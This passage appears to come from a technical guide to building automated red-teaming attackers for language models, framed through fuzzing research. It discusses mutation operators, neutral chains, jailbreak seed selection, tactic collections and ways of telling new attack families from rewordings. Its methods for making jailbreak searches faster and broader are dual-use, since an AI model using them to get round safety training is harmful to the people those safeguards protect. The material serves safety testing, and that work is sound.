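Tuned models are not always too narrow. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models with people using collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer, and 1 divided by that sum is the effective number of answers. (In the example above, the effective number falls from 2.2 to 1.5.) On survey questions, three of the four models had median collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On programming problems,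 which were compared by code similarity rather than exact matches, the ratio ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than people did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. The direction of the error depended on the model and the data, so a builder has to measure it for the particular attacker model and task.

### Sameness within and between models

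*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements. It gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. It then compared the answers by embedding similarity, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

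The second result would be more worrying for someone building an attacker, because it suggests that a second model may add few new ideas, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In their reanalysis of answers from 43 of the original models, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The lower end of the between-model range is therefore about what different ideas would produce. Some excess similarity remains, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

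Counting ideas directly gives a clearer picture. Jiang and colleagues had described the answers to a request for a metaphor about time as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and one to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Across the 43 models, 90.2% of answers used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human sample for comparison. If attack families follow the same pattern, one idea will dominate and many others will be possible but rare. A small query budget limits discovery most in that case.

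The same study shows that a builder who looked only at an embedding measure could wrongly think the repetition problem was largely solved. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request in five ways meant to encourage originality. The strongest version more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 34%, but the model also failed to classify more answers.

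Models also share habits of style. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when describing phone cases, and that two Qwen models returned an identical motto. If an attacker's ideas vary but every attack is written in the same polished prose, the search tests the target only against that prose, and a target trained on those attacks might learn to recognise the prose instead of the trick. Both studies looked at ordinary writing, though, so the extent of these habits in attack prompts still has to be measured.

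### What happens when a model rewrites its own output

All of these measurements use a fixed prompt, but a mutation operator's input changes during the search because successful rewrites become seeds for later ones. Small changes might therefore add up, so that even a model with a strong preference for one form could produce prompts very different from the original seed after many rewrites.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tested this by having models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two forms, so that each resembled the one two rounds earlier. The paper scores this as 1 minus the average share of the text that would need editing to turn one version into the version two rounds before, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B scored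 0.86, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. If versions two rounds apart differed as much as a sentence and its direct paraphrase, the score would be about 0.32.

Paraphrasing is reversible, which helps explain the cycle. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. When each is the most likely rewrite of the other, the process alternates between them. If the chance of returning is 0.9 at each step, the process takes 10 steps on average to escape, and at 0.99 it takes 100. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, including polishing text and translating it back and forth.

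The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the experiment switched randomly between four prompts or four models, and higher temperatures (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely) weakened them only up to the point where the output became nonsense. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text hardly changed the score, while swapping words around in 5% lowered it from 0.77 to 0.62. Telling the model to avoid the previous version as well as the current one produced a three-step cycle. However, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates at each round and kept the most probable, which made cycles more likely. Picking one at random, which is closer to how most attack searches work, reduced the cycling.

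#### Neutral chains

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) reports the most direct test of a language model as a mutation operator. It uses neutral chains, in which the operator repeatedly mutates its own output and the experimenter accepts every valid result. Because the results aren't scored, any narrowing in the results comes from the operator, not selection.

Their chains mutated small programs that steer an agent around a grid. The programming language has 17 building blocks: conditions, loops, sensor checks, directions and actions. At each of 300 steps, the model received the current program and an instruction to change it. If the result broke the language's rules, the model got the error message and tried again. Gurkan and colleagues counted both distinct programs and distinct structures. To get a program's structure, they replaced every action, direction,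 sensor check and logical operator with a placeholder. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard to the right, move forward, otherwise do nothing" are different programs with the same structure.

For comparison, they ran a traditional operator that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. Over 300 steps, it visited about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain.

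The first experiment ran 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, combining 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 structures. 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20, so more than 93% of the steps in those chains returned to a structure already visited. Most chains found nearly all their new structures in the first 50 to 100 steps.

Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the wordings 30 times each from one starting program. The table gives the average numbers of programs and structures after 300 steps. The last row gives the results for the traditional operator, averaged over all three starting programs.

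| Instruction | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (random replacement) | about 270 | about 143 |

The first wording matched the random operator, while the last spent most of its chains rearranging details inside a single structure.

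Part of the gap arises because a model told to make a small mutation is following instructions when it leaves the structure alone, while the random operator can replace most of a program in one step. This doesn't explain why the chains kept returning to earlier programs. Three hundred small changes could lead far from the start, yet five wordings that asked for slight, minor or small changes each produced only four different programs in 300 steps from the smallest starting program.

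The returns were often two-state cycles like those in paraphrasing. In one chain, the model passed through a series of programs and then alternated between two of them for most of the run. Structures usually just repeated from one step to the next. Some chains stayed in one region for dozens of steps, jumped to a quite different program, and got stuck there too.

The effect of wording was large and hard to predict. Asking for a program that "introduces a change to the existing structure" produced 28 programs from the smallest start, while asking for an alternative version "with structural changes" produced 124. The starting program mattered too, though counting only programs could exaggerate its effect. The five wordings that had produced four programs from the smallest start produced between 155 and 241 from the largest, but only four to seven structures. A longer program has more details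 to swap, and a long attack template probably does too, with more names, places and job titles to change around one idea.

The third experiment compared seven models, using the same four wordings and one chain for each combination of model and wording. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs and one structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached 301 programs, a new one at every step, and 225 structures, well above the random operator's average. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. So the narrowness usually seen with language models isn't inherent in using them as mutation operators.

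The ranking of individual models is weak evidence because each combination was run only once, and a single run can be unreliable. From the same starting program, the exploratory wording produced 86 structures in its one run in the first experiment but averaged 140 over 30 runs in the second. The retries may also have added some variety for models that often broke the rules. The study counts structures without running the programs, so many of the random operator's 143 structures may have been useless.

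### One best solution or many different failures

There is good evidence that variety can be overrated. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one that wrote *Verbalized Sampling*, tested 15 models in the same evolutionary search on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving prompts, fitting equations to data and writing rules for packing bins. Each search ran for 30 generations of 10 candidates and drew its parents from the best-scoring fifth of the pool. The models were mostly from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation.

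Average novelty, measured by each candidate's distance from the nearest earlier candidate, did not predict how good the final solution was. The best predictor was how often a search improved on its own best result, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. Strong models made many small improvements within a gradually shrinking area. On the 60-city routes, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B started with similar ability, but Gemini closed in on a cluster of good routes while Mistral kept producing new routes that were no better.

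Zhang and colleagues also replaced part of a strong refiner's output with candidates from a model that was about as capable on its own but worse at refining. Results got much worse on routes and bin packing, and worsened less consistently on prompts. Novelty helped within a generation, but mainly when the search was already concentrated in one area.

This only appears to contradict the worry about repetition, because the study scores a search by its single best solution. Once somebody has the shortest route, the second-shortest is of no use, however different it looks. But a red team's second attack family is still useful after the first is found, because the maker may fix the first and leave the second open. A builder who took the study's result at face value would miss this difference, choosing the attacker model that refines best and ignoring how many structures it visits.

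Suppose one search produces 90 successful attacks that all use fictional framing, and another produces 20 spread over eight families. The second search has a lower success rate, but it gives the target's maker eight weaknesses to fix instead of one. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) sets two objectives for automated red teaming, a high success rate and attacks that differ in meaning. Wallace and colleagues likewise wanted GPT-Red to produce different types of attack even for the same goal and setting, because a varied attacker lets a developer spend a lot of computing power training a defender against it without building many specialised attackers.

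A red team still needs refinement, because a new family often starts with an attempt that almost works, and an operator that jumps elsewhere at every step will never improve it. A model that does badly in a neutral chain may be the right one to refine an attack that another operator found. The neutral chain measures something closer to *p*, the chance of proposing a family, than to *s*, the chance that the proposal works.

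### A neutral chain for attack prompts

None of these studies ran neutral chains on attack prompts, so the results for programs need to be tested on attacks before anyone relies on them. Chains of attack prompts might take longer to start repeating, because English allows far more variation than 17 building blocks, or they might start sooner, because English has far more stock phrases. The test is easy to run because it needs no queries to the target.

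#### What to hold fixed

The chain should use the operator exactly as the search will use it, with the same model version, full prompt and sampling settings. If the search will show the attacker its past attempts, the chain should do so too. Every comparison between models or wordings should start from the same few templates and run for the same number of steps.

The harmful request is best left as a blank that the operator may not alter, as in GPTFuzzer's templates. The chain then varies only the attack around it. (An operator that works by disguising the request needs a harmless stand-in instead.)

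The test should have no target and no score for success. The builder applies the validity check from before the search and accepts every output that is still a real attempt at the assigned goal. This check matters more here than in the program experiments, where a parser could enforce the rules. Without it, a chain can drift into text that is no longer an attack, which will look like variety. When an output fails the check, the model tries again from the same input, and the builder records the failure because retries add to the compute the operator uses.

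Similar wordings gave very different results for programs, so it makes sense to test several wordings, with several chains for each. Running ten chains of 100 steps for each of five wordings requires 5,000 attacker calls, plus retries. A smaller trial can eliminate the worst wordings first.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret:

- **Separate rewrites.** The builder has the operator rewrite the starting template 100 times, always from the original. If these rewrites cover many families and the chain covers few, the operator has range but gets trapped by its own output. If both cover few, it is narrow from that template. Many attack searches rewrite each seed only a few times, so the separate rewrites may be the better guide to their early stages.
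- **Random assembly.** A simple program picks a framing, a speaker and a format at random from lists and joins them into a template. It plays the part of the random operator in Gurkan and colleagues' study. If the counting method finds many families in its output but few in the model's, the method is capable of detecting variety and the model isn't supplying it. The output will be clumsy, and it can include only ideas that somebody put on the lists.

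#### Counting wordings and families

The builder needs separate running totals of distinct wordings and distinct families. Wordings are easy to count with a script that ignores spacing and capital letters and treats two texts as the same if only a small share of the words differ. The script can also compare each text with the one two steps earlier, which detects when the model is alternating between two texts.

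Attacks have to be labelled by family, because no parser can extract the idea behind an attack. Before looking at any output, the builder should write down the families and the rules for telling them apart, including a label for attacks that fit none of them. A person or a language model then labels each text without knowing which operator produced it. If a model does the labelling, a person should check a sample, especially the texts the model could not place. An attack that belongs to two families, such as a fictional framing that also uses a code, should count towards both. Embedding distance cannot replace the labels, for the reasons that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

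The number of families alone can hide a lopsided distribution. Suppose a chain yields 280 wordings in three families, with shares of 90%, 8% and 2%. The sum of the squared shares is about 0.82, so the effective number of families is only 1.2. Reporting the largest family's share next to the total makes the same point more simply. (If many attacks count towards two families, the shares should be of labels and not of texts, so that they still add up to 100%.)

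#### What a plateau means

If both totals stop rising, the chain is probably in a cycle, and more steps will add little. The comparison with the text two steps earlier will usually confirm this. If the number of wordings keeps rising while the number of families stays flat, the operator is changing details around the same ideas. This case is easier to miss because the log fills with attacks that look new. If both totals keep rising, the builder should read some of the late outputs, because the validity check may be too lenient or the family labels too fine.

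A plateau does not show that the operator can't produce the missing families. If the steps were independent, 100 in a row without a new family would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new one was below about 3% per step. A family with a 1% chance per step could easily go unseen in those 100 steps, and a search of 800 queries would probably find it. But the steps in a chain aren't independent, and a hundred steps spent alternating between two texts show how the operator rewrites those two texts and almost nothing about how it would rewrite others. Some of the program chains also jumped to new regions after long stagnation. Restarting from a different template is a better test than letting a stuck chain continue.

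In a real search, selection might push the operator out of a cycle by discarding the texts that keep it there, or trap it more firmly by rewarding the dominant family. Gurkan and colleagues leave this question open. A builder can check by running a short search with each of two operators whose chains have clearly different family counts, using the same target, seeds and number of queries. If the operator with more families in its chains also finds more families of working attacks, the chain is a useful way to choose between operators for that kind of target. Otherwise, the builder should choose based on the search results.

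## Choosing seeds and dictionaries

An operator's findings also depend on the material it starts with. A builder with a narrow attacker model can still widen the search by giving the model better starting inputs, or fragments it would rarely generate on its own. Fuzzers rely on both, largely because random edits almost never pass one kind of check.

### The fixed-value problem

Many programs check an input for a particular value before doing anything else with it. Suppose a program compares four bytes of a file with a constant and continues only if all four match. Four bytes can take 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. This program responds to three correct bytes the same way as to none, unlike the "bad!" program, which checked its characters one at a time. The fuzzer therefore has no reason to keep an input that is partly correct.

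At 10,000 runs a second, a fuzzer that put random values into the right four bytes would need about five days on average to match a four-byte constant. Real fuzzers don't know which bytes matter, and if the fuzzer also has to guess among 1,000 positions, the average rises to more than 13 years. An eight-byte constant would take about 58 million years even in a known position.

With a dictionary, the fuzzer inserts whole values instead of guessing them. Trying 100 dictionary entries at each of 1,000 positions takes 100,000 runs, or ten seconds. If the constant is in the dictionary, the probability of a correct proposal rises from about one in 4.3 trillion to one in 100,000.

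Someone who knows the file format can write the dictionary by hand. It is a plain text file with one quoted string per line, and *Fuzzing dictionary*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, says the same file works in several popular fuzzers. Software can also generate a dictionary. AFL flips bytes in the sample files and picks out strings that seem to affect how the program reacts, though according to its manual, a supplied dictionary works much better. Other tools collect constants and keywords from the program's source code.

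Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole*, measured the benefit by running nine fuzzers on 21 programs for 24 hours, five times each. A dictionary extracted from the source code raised AFL's average coverage from 4,626 jumps between blocks of code to 5,094, a gain of 10.1%. The effect varied widely between programs. Coverage rose from 156 to 801 on jhead, which reads JPEG files, but only from 6,458 to 6,465 on re2, which handles search patterns. Of the equality checks that stopped the plain fuzzers but not the assisted ones, 92.3% compared part of the input with a constant.

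Irrelevant entries use up runs, so a bigger dictionary can be worse. Wu and colleagues took 268 checks that other methods had passed but dictionaries had not. When they gave each seed the constants from the checks it had reached and failed, the fuzzer passed 251 of the 268 checks within three hours. Their own fuzzer, which builds a separate dictionary for each seed in this way, covered 18.4% more jumps than AFL with one dictionary for the whole program.

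#### Comparison tracing

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) showed how a fuzzer can recover fixed values without a dictionary. The method works because programs often compare part of the input directly with the value they require.

Suppose a file has to start with "MAGICHDR" and the current input is "TestSeedInput". The fuzzer runs the program once, slowly, and records both sides of every comparison. One record pairs "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer finds "TestSeed" in the input, replaces it, and runs the program on "MAGICHDRInput", which passes the check. It also tries values one higher and one lower, because the record doesn't show whether the program was testing for "equal" or "less than".

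Sometimes the recorded value occurs in many places in the input. A small disk image may be 64 KB of mostly zeros, so a comparison involving a single zero gives more than 60,000 positions to try. The fuzzer first replaces as many bytes as it can with random ones without changing the program's path. The recorded value then changes too, and far fewer positions match it.

Aschermann and colleagues tested this on a program that reads PNG images. With the program's checksums switched off, the tracing fuzzer reached the same coverage as an ordinary fuzzer with a complete hand-made dictionary, though it took a little longer. When the checksums were on, the dictionary made little difference, but the tracing fuzzer got past the checksums because it could also repair them.

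AFL++ now includes a version of the method, described in *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022), and *ROSA* (2025) calls the fixed-value problem a "historical limitation". Tracing still fails when a program transforms its input before the comparison, for instance by decompressing it, because the recorded value no longer appears in the input. *SplITS* (2023) describes another case, in which firmware reads text one character at a time between readings from other devices, so neighbouring characters lie far apart in the fuzzer's input. In the 271 failed checks that Wu and colleagues examined, REDQUEEN had found the right constant but not where to put it.

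A language model doesn't check a prompt against a stored constant, so an attacker targeting a chatbot has no comparison to record. The closest equivalent is probably gradient methods, which use the model's internals to work out which changes to a prompt would help, but these need full access to the model. Attackers without that access get their dictionary entries mainly from attacks that have worked before.

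### Past failures as examples

In *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave language models this kind of record and had them write programs to test PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks. They assumed that a language model tends to write ordinary programs, like those in its training data. Developers already run such programs on these libraries every day, so more of them will rarely expose anything new.

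The FuzzGPT system drew on 1,750 pieces of code from PyTorch's bug records and 633 from TensorFlow's. By default, it showed a language model six random examples, each with a library function, a short description of the bug and the code that triggered it. The model then had to describe a possible bug in another function and write code to trigger it. Another version gave the model the beginning of an old bug-triggering program to finish, and a third fine-tuned the model on the whole collection.

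All three versions of FuzzGPT ran between 31% and 34% of PyTorch's lines of code. TitanFuzz, an earlier fuzzer that used language models without bug examples, ran 21%, and fuzzers without language models ran about 14%. On TensorFlow, FuzzGPT's best version ran 54%, against 40% for TitanFuzz. FuzzGPT made these gains even though many of its unusual programs failed to run properly. Only 6% of the completion version's PyTorch programs were valid, yet that version covered more of PyTorch than the other two.

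FuzzGPT found 76 bugs, and the libraries' developers confirmed 49 as previously unknown. Deng and colleagues then checked whether simpler methods could have found those 49. TitanFuzz could find 11 of them, and rerunning the old bug-triggering programs that the model had been given as examples could find two. The examples had therefore led the model to bugs that they did not contain. In one case, an old report described a crash caused by a tensor (an array of numbers) with a dimension of size zero. The model used such a tensor in a new program and exposed a new bug, a crash while computing gradients.

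A smaller test on 50 PyTorch functions separated the effect of the examples from that of the model. The completion version covered 25,893 lines when the prompt included the start of an old program, and 22,917 when it contained only a description of the task. With the default version, coverage rose with the first few examples and then fell as Deng and colleagues added more, perhaps because the model followed the examples too closely. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for unconventional programs without giving it any examples. This raised the number of functions that its valid programs used from 102 to 212, but line coverage rose by only 1.5%.

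Later work applied the approach to MOJO, a new programming language that language models had hardly been trained on. Huang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *LLMs are All You Need?*, fine-tuned an open model on about 300 bug reports and 1,500 samples of MOJO syntax and documentation. Their fuzzer found 13 bugs, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o found none. However, learning the syntax could explain most of the difference, because 98% of the fine-tuned model's programs were valid, compared with 9% of GPT-4's and 26% of GPT-4o's. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the bug reports helped.

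Huang and colleagues also noticed that their fuzzer kept calling Python libraries. They suspect that their prompts and training data overemphasized MOJO's links with Python, and they reduced that emphasis. An automated attacker given example attacks is likewise likely to copy their incidental features as well as the useful ones.

### How much good seeds help

In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared sets of jailbreak seeds on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted human-written attacks much better than the other two models they tested. They first tried each of their 77 human-written templates on 100 harmful questions. No template worked on 46 of the questions, and 47 of the templates failed on every question.

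They then ran GPTFuzzer on each of the 46 resistant questions, with up to 500 queries per question. In separate searches, they gave it 50,000 queries to find templates that worked across all 100 questions. The last column of the table shows the share of those 100 questions solved by at least one of the search's five best templates.

| Seeds | Resistant questions solved | Average queries per question | All questions, five best templates |
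|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 178 | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 93% |

Good seeds made the search much faster. The five best templates had all failed on the 46 resistant questions, but turning them into working attacks took about 22 queries. Starting from templates that had never worked on anything was much slower, but still led to attacks on 21 questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that these templates contain sound techniques that are too weak as written, or that the target's training had covered those particular texts.

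In the larger searches, the gap between the best and worst seeds shrank to three points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the ample budget of 50,000 queries, but each new template used 100 queries, one per question, so a search could test only 500 templates. Searches on a single resistant question had the same limit. The larger searches got much better feedback, because they could keep a template that solved one easy question and improve it. The final score also includes the 54 questions that the human templates had already solved, which leaves less room for a difference.

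The experiment counted only solved questions, so it can't show which seeds led the search to more kinds of attack. The five best seeds might all have used the same idea, and the searches that scored 96% and 93% might have found the same families or different ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions or structures with the seeds, and that finding novel attack patterns is very hard. A builder who wants a high success rate quickly should start from the five best templates, but one who wants to know the range of the target's weaknesses would do better with the best template from each family, even if some families have low success rates.

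### Collections of tactics

A collection of tactics is the closest thing a language-model attacker has to a dictionary, because it stores each idea as a short label or description, whereas a template ties the idea to a particular wording. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mined such tactics from jailbreaks found in the wild, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) extracted tactics, including forceful language and deceptive framing, from the related WildJailbreak dataset and pooled them for use with plain harmful requests from other datasets.

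The waiting-time formula shows why this can help. If an attacker model proposes a tactic with probability 0.0001, a search of 500 queries has about a 5% chance of trying it. If the search instead draws at random from a list of 50 tactics, it will try each one about ten times. But with 5,000 tactics on the list, the chance of trying any particular one falls to about 10%. Long lists therefore need some selection, as when Wu and colleagues' fuzzer gave each seed only the constants relevant to it. Merging near-duplicates is a good first step. The search can then draw a family of tactics and pick a tactic within it.

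Combining tactics produces variety quickly, since a list of 50 gives 19,600 sets of three. These combinations will raise most automatic measures of variety, but they contain only known tactics, and the 50 labels may describe far fewer than 50 families.

The attacker model has to turn a tactic into an attack, whereas a dictionary entry can be inserted into the input unchanged. The model may refuse, do it badly, or write the attack in the same style as all its others. Still, Kritz and colleagues' attackers could carry out human strategies that they had not proposed themselves, so a list of tactics can supply some of the ideas a model doesn't come up with on its own.

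### The pull towards known attacks

A search that starts from known attacks makes most of its attempts near them. Rahman and colleagues let their attack program revise its list of tactics as it ran, and looked at which tactics it kept most often across 24 pairs of attacker and target. They had supplied six of the top eight. The two new ones, "progressive context anchoring" and "incremental context framing", appeared in the final lists of 67% and 50% of the pairs. The program could evidently add to its list, but both names suggest building up a context step by step, so the two may belong to one family. Also, how often the program kept a tactic doesn't show how much that tactic contributed.

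Known attacks are a lopsided sample. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) grouped jailbreak techniques into seven families and found that one of them, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51% of the dialogues from a human red-teaming challenge. About half of the seeds drawn at random from those dialogues would use that family. Expert collections can favour other techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from a bug bounty programme, government red teams and published research to cover a broad range of techniques, but 19 of them used ciphers.

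Leaving out the seeds doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker model without examples defaults to the forms it generates most often. A sensible compromise is to give part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, to a search without seeds or examples, and to compare the attack families it finds with those from the seeded search.

### Choosing, holding out and refreshing seeds

The builder should collect seeds from several kinds of source, label them by family, and limit the number from each family. Using an existing classification scheme can save work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and labels each attack by its dominant mechanism. A builder can run every seed against the target once to see which work. The builder shouldn't discard all the seeds that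 fail, since Yu and colleagues got useful attacks from such seeds. Failed seeds can stay in the pool with a smaller share of the budget, particularly when they are the only examples of their family.

To test whether the search can find attack families it wasn't given, the builder should remove every seed, example and tactic from some families that work against the target. If the search still finds a removed family, it can reach at least one that nobody gave it. If it doesn't, the builder knows of a specific gap. Testing ten families this way takes five searches if two are held out at a time.

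The held-out family of attacks has to be absent from every part of the set-up, including the operator's instructions. Each attack needs more than one label, because an attack labelled "fictional framing" may also contain the trick that the builder is trying to withhold. The builder should also confirm beforehand that the held-out attacks succeed against the current target. If they don't, a search that fails to find them may not have missed any working attack.

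A subtler leak comes from the attacker model's training data, which may include years of published jailbreaks. If the model rediscovers one of those, it may simply have memorized it. Private attacks, such as recent bug bounty submissions, are a stricter test as long as they remain private. The MLCommons benchmark similarly keeps its attack set secret to discourage developers from fitting their models to it.

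Seeds also go out of date. Yu and colleagues show a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT and failed on the next, then worked again after they added new text at the beginning. A builder should therefore retest the seeds on each new version of the target and add recent attacks, but an old family of attacks may still work even if its best-known wording no longer does. It also helps to keep one fixed set of seeds for comparison, because if the seeds and the target both change, a different success rate could be due to either.

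### Telling a new attack from a new wording

Software testers have a similar problem, because many crashes can come from one bug. Aschermann and colleagues found crashes in three programs and, by examining the code, traced them all to the same error in a shared library. A language model's failures can't be traced to a faulty line of code in this way, so the builder has to compare attacks by experiment.

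The search log should record which seed each attack came from and every version in between. A person can then compare a successful attack with its original seed and the few most similar texts in the collection, using word overlap and embedding distance only to find those texts. Many attacks that seemed new will turn out to be familiar when compared this way.

For the rest, the builder can take the attack apart. Suppose a search starts from a fictional framing and ends with an attack that uses the same framing but also asks for the answer as a spreadsheet. The builder makes one version with only the framing and another with only the spreadsheet, keeps the harmful request the same, and runs each version 50 times:

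- If the framing alone works about as often as the full attack, the search has reworded its seed.
- If the spreadsheet alone works, it has found something that deserves a family of its own.
- If neither works without the other, the combination is the discovery.

The framing-only version should be as polished as the full attack, or better writing could be mistaken for a new idea. Another useful comparison is to instruct the operator to rewrite the original seed 50 times without changing the idea. If those rewrites succeed as often as the new attack, the attack's extra features probably add little.

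Deng and colleagues' two checks also work well here. Rerunning the seeds unchanged shows what the collection could already do, and an equally long search without seeds shows what the attacker would have found anyway. If the seeded search finds an attack family that neither check produces, that is the best evidence that seeds and search together achieved something new.

For the target's maker, the most practical test is whether an existing fix stops the attack. If a filter or a round of safety training blocks fresh examples of the seed's family but not the new attack, the maker has more work to do, whether or not the attack is called novel. If the fix also misses the fresh examples, it was probably too narrow, and the test can't show whether the attack is novel. An attack that passes all these tests may still be new only to this builder, so it is worth searching published collections before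 announcing a discovery.

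## Choosing the mutation operators and how often to use each

Seeds and dictionaries supply the material for a search, and the mutation operators determine what the search can make from it. The builder picks a set of operators and divides the available tries among them. Fuzzing researchers have worked extensively on dividing the tries, usually for small gains. For language-model attackers, the choice of operators seems to matter more than how the tries are divided.

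### What a fuzzer's operators can reach

*DARWIN* (Jauernig, Jakobovic and colleagues, 2022) lists AFL's 15 basic random edits. AFL++ has 32. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) divides these into unit edits, which make small changes such as flipping a bit, and chunk edits, which delete or otherwise disrupt whole blocks.

| Edit | Reaches easily | Almost never produces |
|---|---|---|
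| Flip a bit, or add to or subtract from a few bytes | Wrong lengths, flags and counts in a file that is otherwise intact | Anything that needs several matching changes |
| Set a field to an extreme value | Errors at the limits of a number's range | A particular constant that isn't on the list of extremes |
| Delete, copy or overwrite a block | Missing, repeated or misplaced sections | Content that the file didn't already have |
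| Splice two files together | Features of both files in one input | A feature that neither file has |
| Stack several random edits ("havoc") | Inputs several changes away from the seed | Valid text in a strict format |
| Edit according to a grammar | Valid inputs that get past the parser | Malformed inputs, or features missing from the grammar |

Splicing can find bugs by reusing files from earlier in a search. In one of Jauernig and colleagues' experiments, it combined a file from early in the run with one from the middle and exposed a memory leak that had been in objcopy, a tool for copying compiled programs, for more than 24 years.

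Random byte edits rarely turn one valid C program into another, so fuzzers that test compilers often generate programs from a description of the language. Writing that description takes a lot of work. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) gives the example of Csmith, a C program generator that needed 80,000 lines of code to follow one version of the C standard. An ordinary grammar can't express some rules, such as defining a variable before using it.

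One system uses a language model to write a generator, the program that produces test inputs. The system starts with a generator that outputs random text, and the model changes it in one of three ways: joining the start of one generator to the end of another, cutting a generator short and completing it, or rewriting a few missing lines. The system keeps the generators that together reach the most code in the program being tested. In 14 days, it found five bugs in the newest version of cvc5, a program that solves logical formulas.

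A generator that follows the rules will rarely test what happens when an input breaks them. Chen and colleagues therefore pass its outputs as seeds to an ordinary mutation-based fuzzer, so the search starts with valid inputs and later tries damaged versions of them.

Another approach keeps the byte edits but uses a decoder to turn any sequence of bytes into a valid input. According to *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing*, a small change to the bytes can then cause a large, destructive change in the decoded input. For example, if one byte sets the length of a list, changing it can alter the meaning of every byte that follows. Language-model operators can behave similarly, since changing a few words in the instruction greatly changed how far the neutral chains travelled.

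### How the number of stacked edits sets the distance

In its havoc stage, AFL applies 2^*t* random edits to a seed before it runs the program, with *t* chosen at random. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* calls havoc the most effective of AFL++'s three stages, ahead of splicing and a fixed series of simple edits.

If each edit changes one byte, a stack of *n* edits can change at most *n* bytes. Take the program that crashes on "bad!" and the seed "bill", which differs from it in three letters. One edit can't bridge the gap. Three edits can, if each makes one of the required changes, in any order. The probability is

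3! × (1/1,024)³,

or about one in 179 million. That is far worse than the 4,000 or so tries that AFL needs when it can keep partial successes, but a search that sees only crashes has to cross the gap in one jump.

Large stacks do more damage. Suppose *m* of a file's *L* bytes must stay intact for the program to accept it. If every edit hits a random byte, all *n* edits miss those bytes with probability

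(1 − *m*/*L*)^*n*.

If eight bytes of a 100-byte file are essential, one edit misses all of them 92% of the time, but 64 edits do so only 0.5% of the time. In a 10,000-byte file with eight essential bytes, 64 edits miss them all 95% of the time, so larger files can take more edits.

Koike and colleagues suggest this explanation for a pattern they saw in only half of the programs they tested, where small stacks accounted for fewer discoveries as the files got larger. When their fuzzer learned stack sizes for the database program SQLite, it used a single edit 39% of the time for files under 100 bytes and 64 edits 46% of the time for files between 10,000 and 100,000 bytes. On the XML parser libxml2, it used 64 edits most often even for the smallest files, so the best number has to be learned for each target.

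When a language model performs the mutation, how far the new template ends up from the original depends on how much each instruction lets the model change and how many times the model rewrites the template before the search tests it. Repeating the same instruction may add little, because a second paraphrase often moves the template back towards the original. Applying different operators in sequence, such as merging two templates and then shortening the result, is a better way to make larger changes.

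### Operators that use a language model

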